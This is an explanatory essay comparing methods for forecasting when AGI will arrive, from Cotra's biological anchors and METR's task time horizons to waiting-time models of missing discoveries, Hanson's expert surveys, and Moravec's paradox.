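| Anchor | Approximate FLOP | Cotra's weight | What it implies about complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^24 | 5% | Designers can find a compact learner that needs no more experience than a child |
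| Neural network, short data points | 10^32 | 20% | Present methods are enough, and quick feedback can teach the necessary skills |
| Neural network, medium | 10^35 | 30% | Present methods are enough, but some skills need hours or days of experience per lesson |
| Neural network, long | 10^38 | 15% | The same, with lessons that last months or years |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | The learner is short, but finding it takes a long search |
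| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | Nobody finds a shortcut, so the whole search has to be repeated |

The weights Cotra gave the anchors add up to 90%. She kept the other 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are far too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains.

The evolution anchor is the most unusual of these, because it measures the effort of discovering intelligence in computation. Human designers can surely do better than random mutation, so it seems a generous upper limit, but it could be too low if intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a trillion, only that planet's inhabitants can make the estimate, and they would be leaving out the computation on all the planets where it didn't evolve.

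According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the economist David Roodman mainly criticized the draft's "ecumenical" approach of giving some weight to every anchor. Combining two independent measurements of the same quantity should give a narrower estimate, but Cotra's weighted average stays extremely wide because she treats the anchors as rival hypotheses, at most one of which is right. This is an honest way to express uncertainty, but it makes the median depend heavily on weights she chose by judgement.

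### From operations to a year

To get a date, Cotra needed three trends. In slightly simplified form, she assumed the following:

- A dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020, and this doubles every 2.5 years as chips improve.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result about every 2.5 years.
- The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The cost doubles every two years until it reaches about 1% of American GDP, here taken as $250 billion.

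At 2020 prices, the lifetime anchor's 10^24 operations cost only $10 million. GPT-3 had already used about a third of that amount and wasn't close to transformative, which is a good reason to give this anchor little weight. The evolution anchor takes much longer to become affordable:

1. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 operations. Five years of better algorithms make them worth four times as much, or 1.6 × 10^27 at 2020 efficiency.
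2. Reaching 10^41 takes another 46 doublings.
3. Until 2041, spending, chips and algorithms together provide 1.3 doublings a year, or about 21 in total.
4. Spending then stops growing, and the last 25 doublings come at 0.8 a year. They take 31 years, so the date is 2072.

Replacing the lifetime anchor with the evolution anchor changes the date from "already affordable in 2020" to 2072. The medium neural network anchor gives 2047, close to Cotra's overall median of about 2050.

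### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Yudkowsky called this kind of forecast a trick that never works. He argued that the amount of computation a brain uses is a fact about brains, and that a machine with a different design may use computation in a completely different way. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers with a tiny fraction of the activity a person's brain uses for the same task, while a badly designed AI might need far more computation than a brain does. On this view, the amount of computation AGI requires depends on what researchers know, and falls as they learn more.

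He also pointed to an earlier attempt by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second and expected computers to match people by about 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed well before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the report to set rough limits, not to pick a year. If even a repeat of evolution might become affordable this century, someone who expects AGI to take longer has to explain why. Cotra's defenders could add that she put most of her weight on the neural network anchors, which use evidence from machine learning as well as biology.

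Yudkowsky's objection is sound. The brain doesn't determine how much computation a different design needs, and Cotra's model represents new ideas only as a steady rate of improvement, so it can't account for a sudden discovery. But the objection doesn't provide another way to estimate a date. Yudkowsky declined to give a date, although he admitted that his own behaviour suggested a median well before 2050.

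### The parameter that was most wrong

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the essayist Scott Alexander wrote that her model had been impressively right about most of its disputed premises, including the importance of scale and the coming boom in AI investment. But he thought its forecast of the 2050s was no longer plausible, because most serious estimates now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

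Alexander blames Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress for making her date too late. She had relied on an OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She then rounded the rate of progress down. In the comments on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says the OpenAI study was the only one of its kind at the time, and that her date would have been much too late even if she had rounded up.

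Later estimates for language models are mostly higher. The 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023 works out at 2.5× a year, and Epoch AI's rough figure is 10× a year once better data and other changes are included. If each rate had applied since 2020 and nothing else in the calculation had changed, the dates would be:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Source of the rate | Date for 10^35 FLOP | Date for 10^41 FLOP |
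|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Approximately Cotra's assumption | 2047 | 2072 |
| 1.7× | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 2039 | 2056 |
| 2.5× | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2035 | 2044 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's rough estimate | 2028 | 2032 |

At 10× a year, even repeating evolution becomes feasible in 2032. This rate can matter as much as the choice of anchor, and researchers still disagree on its value. Patel and Han's experiments with models from 2019 to 2025 imply only about 1.6× a year. Part of the disagreement may come from the scale at which researchers measure, since the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with the size of the training run. If so, there may be no single yearly rate.

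A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that if the study had given a higher rate, social pressure might have led Cotra to adjust something else until the answer sounded reasonable. Alexander says he looked into this and became less inclined to believe it. The commenter points out that Cotra's 2022 update changed about five things, and none of them was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. This shows that a careful forecaster could have got a range of dates from the same model, though it doesn't show bad faith.

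Cotra now works at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and no longer bases forecasts on the brain. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026), Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation from AI's effect on AI research implies superintelligence within a year.

### Measuring difficulty in working time

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It chose this measure because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with single steps, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is expected to complete half the time. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

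METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects over a hundred self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks, it relies on estimates.
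3. The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for cheating.
4. A curve fitted to the results gives the chance of success at each task length.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, h was at least 16 hours, and the 80% horizon was about 4 hours. If h is exactly 16, those two points give β = 1, which means that the odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. The odds are 4 to 1 at 4 hours, 2 to 1 at 8 and even at 16. At 167 hours, a month of full-time work, the model would succeed about 9% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to stick to tasks of about ten minutes.

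A time horizon isn't a sharp boundary between the tasks a model can do and those it can't. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend and the end of the scale

GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do tasks that take people about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024 and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, according to Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR's first paper found that this task length, called the time horizon, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which added more long tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

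The most recent points are the least certain. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the confidence interval that Lee cites runs from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, and the January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Recent estimates also depend more on the statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a correction in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less. When METR added the reading for Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the "at least" in that reading reflects the limit of the test.

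*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised version of METR's time horizon measure, released on 20 November, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

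Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate indirectly that the best available models have horizons of 30 to 40 hours.

### Extrapolating to a month

A month-long task, at 167 hours, is 3.4 doublings from the May 2026 reading of 16 hours. AI would reach it in May 2028 if each doubling takes seven months, or in March 2027 if each takes 89 days.

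The starting point matters as much as the rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's published data on its own researchers' tasks. He calculates that AI achieves 80% success only on those tasks that take up to about 16 minutes, even after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools. The same method gives 9 minutes at Google.

| Starting point | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 89 days |
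|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success, 16 hours in May 2026 | May 2028 | March 2027 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success, 4 hours in May 2026 | Mid-2029 | August 2027 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% success, 16 minutes in October 2026 | Early 2032 | Early 2029 |

Naam also argues that the horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, which would make the last row too early. But the figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest faster growth at lower success rates. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the horizon at that level of success had more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if agents are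 getting better at hard tasks but still fail unpredictably at easy ones. OpenAI collected the data itself, and its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

### Are long tasks only longer?

Every date in that table depends on the assumption that a month-long task needs only the kinds of ability that a day-long task needs. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, showed in 2025 that a constant risk of failure per hour would produce roughly the pattern METR sees. If he is right, AI can go from 16-hour tasks to month-long ones by making about a tenth as many fatal errors per hour. Task length would then be a good measure of difficulty, and forecasters wouldn't need to know how many separate abilities intelligence contains.

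But by the third week of a project, people have learned things that nobody could have told them on the first day, so a month-long task may require continual learning, which is on Hassabis's list of gaps. Long projects also involve choosing what to work on and judging results that no program can score, and METR's original tasks mostly left these out. If an ability becomes essential only in projects longer than a week, we can't tell from the trend up to 16 hours that AI systems lack it.

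METR found some evidence of such a limit by measuring money instead of time. It gave six models up to $10,000 a run to speed up the training of a small language model, the task in a public contest where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two models achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and that none was better value than a person beyond a budget of $3,300. Agents were often cheaper than people on small problems but fell behind as the budget grew. This was a single contest in which people had already optimised the training heavily, and newer models may do better.

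Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, says that a 50% success rate is a low bar for reliability and that METR's graph covers software, not general intelligence. He also thinks that much of the recent gain came from adding tools such as code interpreters, so scaling alone might not sustain it. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers the tasks contrived and the sample of human testers too small and unrepresentative to support any conclusion about the economy. METR itself says that agents do worse on messier work, and it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. But it has found similar exponential trends in other fields, so a field with a shorter horizon might be only a few years behind.

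The trend might also change for reasons unrelated to missing abilities. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers can quickly raise the share of computation they spend on reinforcement learning only while that share is small. The essay still gives a median of three years to AGI. Horizons might instead grow faster than exponentially. A person who can manage a six-month project can usually manage a year-long one, so beyond some point extra length may add little difficulty. METR tested a faster-than-exponential curve on models released up to March 2025, and a plain exponential fitted the data better.

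## How the number of missing pieces becomes a date

METR's trend gives a date for AGI only if longer tasks need no new kind of ability. A forecaster who thinks discoveries are still missing has to estimate how many remain, how often researchers make them and whether people can work on several at once. A simple model shows how each of these affects the date, but it is only an illustration because nobody has measured any of the three.

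### Discoveries in sequence

Suppose AGI needs k more discoveries, and researchers can't start on one until they have made the one before. They make one every two years on average, and the chance of success in any month is always the same, however long they have been trying. The mean wait for all k discoveries is then 2k years. The chance of having them all within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!), with x = t/2

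Here x is the average number of discoveries in t years, and the formula subtracts the chance of making fewer than k.

| Discoveries needed | Mean wait | Middle 80% of outcomes | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 0.2 to 4.6 years | 92% |
| 5 | 10 years | 4.9 to 16 years | 11% |
| 20 | 40 years | 29 to 52 years | About 3 in a trillion |

With many steps, the date is later, but lucky and unlucky waits tend to cancel out, so the uncertainty is smaller relative to the total wait. The last figure is not literally believable, because the chance that the model is wrong is far greater than 3 in a trillion.

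### Problems in parallel

Now suppose AGI needs solutions to n independent problems. Each has its own team and takes ten years on average, with the same kind of random wait. AGI arrives when the last team succeeds, and the mean wait is

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) years

That comes to 10 years for one problem, 23 for five and 36 for twenty. With twenty teams, the first success takes only six months on average, because it can come from any of them. Once only one problem remains, it takes another ten years on average. The teams would typically solve fifteen of the twenty problems in about 13 years, then take another 23 to solve the other five. Someone who extrapolated from the first 13 years would expect to finish in four or five more.

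The same effect applies to the three gaps Hassabis named. If each takes an average of ten years to close, teams working on them in parallel would need about 18 years to close all three, not ten.

Parallel work saves time only if there are enough researchers. If a fixed group splits up to work on twenty problems at once, each problem takes longer, and solving them all takes 200 years, the same as solving them one at a time.

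### When the number is unknown

Forecasters don't know k. Suppose one thinks AGI is equally likely to need one discovery or twenty in sequence, with discoveries again arriving at a rate of one every two years. Her chance of AGI within five years is half of 92%, or 46%. The twenty-step case adds almost nothing, so her short-term forecast depends almost entirely on how strongly she believes that one discovery is enough.

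Her mean wait for AGI is 21 years and her median is about 16, but neither of her two hypotheses makes AGI likely in the sixteenth year. If five years pass without AGI, she should cut her belief in the one-discovery case from 50% to about 8%. Her chance of AGI in the next five years then falls to 7%. A forecaster can therefore consistently give AGI a nearly even chance in the next five years and a very low chance in the five after that.

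### Hanson's subfields

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson tried to judge the remaining distance to human ability without counting discoveries. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 and had just returned to a conference on probabilistic methods. He guessed that this part of AI had covered 5–10% of the distance in 20 years. A few others at the conference with 20 years in the field roughly agreed and had noticed no acceleration.

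If 20 years of work covers 5% of the distance, the whole journey takes 400 years and 380 remain. If it covers 10%, 180 remain. Hanson stated his conclusion more loosely, as probably at least a century and "maybe a great many centuries" at current rates of progress. He went on asking researchers until 2017, and some of their answers were very different:

| Field | Researcher and year | Progress in 20 years | Date at a constant pace |
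|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Natural language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Above human level throughout | Already passed |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1%, accelerating | After 3990 |
| Natural language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10%, accelerating | 2196 |

The estimates for language have proved inaccurate. People now use general-purpose language models to write articles and legal briefs, about 170 years before the date Kautz's answer implies. Progress on analogy has also been much faster than 5% in 20 years. In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that GPT-3 matched or beat students on most of their analogy problems, including letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell had studied. Lewis and Mitchell then showed that GPT models did much worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet,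 while people still did well, so those models had not fully solved analogy.

Robotics supports Hanson's view better. Patel reports that Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough in 2027 to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That is a modest target, but reaching it would mean that robotics had advanced much faster than under 1% in 20 years.

Hanson's calculation assumed that the pace would stay constant, but several researchers he asked after 2012 told him it was already rising. The calculation also treats progress in each field as separate, but one design, the transformer, improved translation, question answering and programming together. Hanson asked only about fields as people had defined them 20 years earlier, because otherwise researchers might pick areas that had happened to go well. This was sensible, but it left out any new area that might matter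 more than the old ones.

Who is asked also has a large effect. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) applied the same arithmetic to Hanson's sample of about 15 experts and to 107 machine-learning researchers from a 2016 survey. It assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

| Respondents | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | 372 years |
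| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in their field (8 people) | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years (38 people) | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 years |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years (69 people) | 24 years |

Each researcher judged progress over the period since they had entered the field, so those who arrived during deep learning's rapid advances averaged over only the fast years, while veterans also included the slow ones. In the 2016 survey, 67% said that progress in their field was accelerating. Which group gives the better forecast depends on whether the recent pace continues, and so far the newcomers look closer to the truth.

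More recent forecasters have also tended to underestimate the pace. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public expected much less progress than happened, as did superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions. AI experts also expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Eighteen months is a short test, and forecasters who are wrong about the pace may still be right about how far there is to go.

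In 2019, Hanson still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. When GPT-3 was the leading language model, he guessed that a computer emulation of a human brain was a bit more likely than an LLM to reach human level first. An emulation would copy the brain's abilities without anyone having to work out what they are, so its arrival date wouldn't depend on k.

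### A simple core and a long wait

Steven Byrnes infers from the brain that general intelligence has a simple core, but in 2025 he put the next paradigm "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050. He defends this range in *Foom & Doom 1* against both shorter and longer estimates, though he says nobody really knows. He reminds people who think it is too soon that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that most researchers ignored deep learning as recently as 2012. He tells people who expect AGI within five years that simple ideas can take a long time to find and that, from what he knows of current research, nobody is that close.

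Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years fits a model with three steps in sequence better than one with a single step. Three steps averaging five years each would put about 80% of the probability in that range. With a single step (k = 1) and the same chance of finding the core every year, no rate of discovery would put more than about 53% there, and the rate that does so also gives a 33% chance of success within five years. So he may expect a few partial insights before the core is complete, or he may be using what he knows about the state of the field, which the model ignores.

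He thinks that once the new kind of AI first does something impressive, it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most two calendar years, to reach superintelligence. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of research between the same two points. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system of the new kind.

His reason is that LLMs become useful early by imitating human text, while a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. It would be unimpressive for a long time, and by the time it could do useful intellectual work, most of the difficulties would be solved. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled player and very little more to make superhuman. He also argues that a slow rise would need an obstacle that takes a long time to remove, and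 he can't think of one.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* disputes the comparison. They estimate from AlphaGo Zero data that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. They add that people could train an early brain-like system partly by imitation, which would make it useful sooner. The commenter thinks inefficiency is what would slow progress, because an early system might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, and researchers would take a while to find algorithms as efficient as the brain's. They therefore expect somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before a gaming card can train a superintelligence. Nobody has built such a system, so Byrnes's 30 person-years is a guess from analogy.

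This last stage hardly affects his forecast, because two years is small compared with a twenty-year range. It mainly affects how much warning people would get.

### How far back a new paradigm has to start

People who think LLMs are the wrong paradigm often conclude that AGI must be far off. In May 2026 Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that this doesn't follow, even if they are right about LLMs. He arranges AI methods in a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017 and chatbots in 2022 to reasoning models in 2024. He thinks the important question is where the branch that leads to AGI separates from the one that leads to today's LLMs.

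He thinks AGI will almost certainly use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun and Marcus usually say that the field went wrong with LLMs, which would mean that researchers need one more advance about as big as the transformer. If the people who blame deep learning itself are right, researchers would need one about as big as deep learning.

To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a years will probably last about a more. His figures match the usual formula:

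chance that the wait exceeds r years = a / (a + r)

The rule gives a median wait of *a* years, with a 25% chance that the wait is shorter than *a*/3 and a 25% chance that it is longer than 3*a*. For the transformer, *a* is nine years, so the median date is 2035 and there is a 25% chance that the wait ends by 2029. The table extends his calculation to other branches and to the later dates.

| Last advance of the same size | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
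|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Late 2026 | 2028 | 2032 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 2046 | 2085 | 2203 |

Alexander expects the wait to be shorter than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers is growing at an unprecedented pace and AI will soon help them. He also doesn't expect a long delay between inventing a method and using it. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he says that developers spent most of that time scaling up and that the computing power for a new method already exists.

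The argument is a good reply to anyone who is sure that AGI is distant. A 25% chance within three to five years is reason enough to prepare. But the same rule gives a 10% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 81 years, so it doesn't support confidence in an early date. The rule is also meant for someone who knows only how long ago the last advance was, and the result depends on which advance they choose. It also covers the wait for only one paradigm, so if AGI needs two in sequence, the waits add up.

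Alexander also argues that laboratories have little reason to risk a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, and then progress continues from where it left off. This assumes that somebody has already proposed the missing idea in some form, as Christiano's account of innovation would predict. If Byrnes is right that no existing theory of the cortex is complete, the laboratories could try every proposal they have and still be stuck.

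In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He bases these dates mostly on trends such as METR's. One of his reasons for later dates is that AI may need a better way to keep learning than the notes it uses now.

### Ideas nobody has listed

Alexander assumes that critics can say roughly where the field went wrong. The harder case is that important ideas are missing and nobody knows what they are or how many there are. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue from 2025 with Abram Demski, argues that this makes a confident early date unjustified. Both men have worked on AI safety. His argument has five steps:

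1. General intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms.
2. A computer doesn't contain these ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge, so without further evidence AGI is probably a long way off.
3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of the ideas.
4. We should therefore be fairly uncertain about the date, with some tilt towards shorter waits because of recent progress.
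5. Being uncertain means spreading the probability over many years, and most of those years are far away.

People usually reply to the third step that LLMs can already do a lot. Benson-Tilsen thinks that when a model does something impressive, people raise their estimate of its intelligence but should also lower their estimate of how much general intelligence the task requires. He attributes the recent gains mostly to human text, which he compares to water from an upstream dam. The level downstream has risen quickly, but the dam is now fully open, so opening it can't raise the level again.

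Demski objects to the second step. He argues that the same reasoning would show that bridges are a long way off even while engineers are building them. He points out that laboratories changed their methods when plain text prediction was no longer enough, first by training on human ratings, which led to ChatGPT, and then by training models to reason. He also cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which transformers trained on roughly as much text as a child encounters performed about as well as GPT-2. He concludes that the need for huge amounts of data isn't fundamental. Benson-Tilsen replies that GPT-2 is far below current models. He predicts that a model trained on ten times what a well-read person has read by age 40 won't match the leading models.

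Another participant, Mateusz, compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole. Demski could suggest a fix for every weakness anyone named, but he should expect more that nobody had named yet. Demski accepted this but said it didn't matter much, because researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like, whereas in AI safety the first problem people miss may be fatal. The researchers also don't have to fix everything themselves if AI becomes good enough to take over the work.

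Benson-Tilsen doubts that extra attempts help much with the kind of idea he has in mind. He says that most people never have one and a few geniuses have several. He thinks automation is unlikely to more than double the speed of the relevant research, and he gives less than a 4% chance that the work laboratories were doing in 2025 leads to AGI by 2030.

The waiting-time model shows how much of this dispute is about the rate of discovery. The next table gives the chance of making every missing discovery within five years, for three ways of being uncertain about a number between 1 and 20:

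| Belief about the number missing | One discovery every 2 years | One every 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every number from 1 to 20 is equally likely | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| Half on 1, half on 20 | 46% | 11% |
| Smaller numbers are likelier, in proportion to 1/k | 42% | 6.5% |

The fifth step of Benson-Tilsen's argument therefore needs more support. The first and third rows both describe someone who doesn't know how many pieces are missing, yet at the faster rate, the chance in one row is more than three times the chance in the other. His argument about the rate is stronger. If the missing ideas are as rare as he thinks, none of these beliefs about the number justifies confidence in an early date.

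He also asked Demski why he put so much probability before 2030 and so little just after it. Demski answered that spending on computation can't keep growing so fast beyond 2028 to 2030, and that if huge investment had failed by then, that would be evidence against the whole approach. Someone who puts half their belief on 1 missing piece and half on 20 would reason similarly. Their chance of AGI drops from 46% in the first five years to 7% in the next five. For someone who thinks every number of pieces is equally likely, it rises slightly, from 12.5% to 14%.

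By the end, Demski had lowered his probability of an intelligence explosion before 2030 from about 50% to 30%. He estimated that laboratories find a major new training method about once every two years, which leaves time for only one or two more before AI becomes a serious help with research. At that rate, the chance of at least one such discovery in the four and a half years to 2030 is 89%, and the chance of at least two is 66%. His 30% therefore implies a probability of a little under 40% that one or two discoveries would be enough, if we ignore the chance that scaling alone works and the time needed to apply them.

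Benson-Tilsen's list of things LLMs probably wouldn't do in the next few years included producing many new mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians and doing insightful science on their own. The AI-assisted results of late 2026 count somewhat against him, especially if the proofs survive checking. But a proof can use only existing concepts, so the results don't directly test his prediction about new ones.

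### The extra premise behind each date

Some forecasters who think few pieces are missing expect AGI early and others expect it late, and the same is true of those who think many are missing. Hassabis suspected in December 2025 that AGI needed one or two more breakthroughs, and now expects it within two to three years. His longer list of abilities from April is consistent with needing only one or two breakthroughs if one breakthrough can supply several abilities. Byrnes also thinks little is missing, but he expects it to be hard to find.

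Kokotajlo doesn't count the gaps, but he told Patel in November that "a lot of the limitations" of current systems, such as their need for huge amounts of data, will "melt away" once AI research is fully automated. He thinks that is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Erdil gives only a 10–20% chance that AI improves itself so dramatically on a fixed stock of chips within three years, which he calls his main difference with Kokotajlo. Hanson expects progress to need many small insights and assumed they would keep arriving at the old pace.

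| | AGI or superintelligence by about 2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| **Few missing pieces** | Hassabis, 2028 to 2029. Premise: laboratories can find one or two more breakthroughs quickly. | Byrnes, probably 2030 to 2050. Premise: LLMs lack the central idea, and nobody is close to finding it. |
| **Many missing pieces** | Kokotajlo, 2027. Premise: AI will soon do the research and close the gaps much faster than people could. | Hanson, a century or more. Premise: each field keeps advancing at its past rate. |

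## Tasks of unequal difficulty and the forecasts for doing all of them

In the model of missing discoveries, each discovery had the same average wait, but some abilities are much harder for machines than others. The forecast date depends on the typical ability if AI has to do most tasks, but on the hardest ability if it has to do every task. Two forecasters can therefore agree on when AI will be able to do nearly all tasks and still be decades apart on when it will be able to do all of them.

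### Moravec's paradox

People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how hard they find it, which is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine. Moravec made this point in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, writing that it was fairly easy to give a computer an adult's skill at draughts or intelligence tests but "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes the passage in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) and gives the example of a chess-playing robot, for which moving the pieces is harder than working out how to beat a grandmaster.

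Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have had to see, balance and grab things for hundreds of millions of years, and the ones that did it badly left fewer descendants. Abstract reasoning is recent by comparison. In a passage that You On AI Field Guide's *Moravec's Paradox* quotes, he called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because much older, mostly unconscious skills support it. An engineer building a robot hand therefore has to match skills that evolution refined over a very long time, whereas people play chess with a brain that evolved for other purposes.

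Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that a skill's age can't fully explain how hard it is to automate. Communication is an old skill too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil thinks natural selection put little pressure on communication, because an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species communicates badly. In his version, a skill is hard to automate if it is old and also mattered a lot for survival and reproduction.

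He also explains why such skills look easy. Long selection has made nearly everyone about equally good at them, and people think a task is easy when the best performers are hardly better than average. Nobody is ten times better than average at walking across a room, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil therefore expects AI to master a task earlier if people with the same amount of training differ widely in how well they do it.

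On this basis he predicted in December 2024 that AI would first automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, and art that needs no physical skill, such as novels and music. He expected mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to keep their jobs longer. Earlier predictions of this kind have proved inaccurate. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne assumed that computers could take over a job only if programmers could plan for every contingency. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes how generative AI overturned that assumption.

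### Evolution or data

Most of Erdil's predictions also follow from a simpler explanation. The internet holds enormous amounts of mathematics, code and prose, and a computer can check many mathematical answers and programs automatically, so developers can train models on these tasks by reinforcement learning. Nobody has a comparable record of what people's fingers feel as they tie a shoelace, and a robot that learns by trial and error has to make its attempts in real time. Erdil accepts part of this explanation, since he expects earlier automation wherever AI can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

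In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox, that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and that it can't predict which problems will turn out to be hard. Suppose difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are unrelated, so that a quarter of all tasks are easy for both, a quarter are hard for both, and the rest are easy for one and hard for the other. If researchers ignore the tasks that are easy for both as trivial and those that are hard for both as hopeless, every task they discuss will fit the paradox. The essay *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* similarly concludes that the two kinds of difficulty are unaligned rather than opposite.

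To separate the evolutionary explanation from the one based on data, researchers need tasks on which the two disagree:

| | Plenty of data or automatic scoring | Little data and no easy scoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Old, heavily selected skill** | Recognising objects in photographs | Handling unfamiliar objects in a kitchen |
| **Recent skill** | Programming, competition mathematics | Running a company, judging a research proposal |

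Both explanations imply that AI will master programming early and kitchen work late. But if evolution determines how hard a task is for AI, interpreting photographs should be hard and running a company fairly easy, and if data determines it, the reverse should be true.

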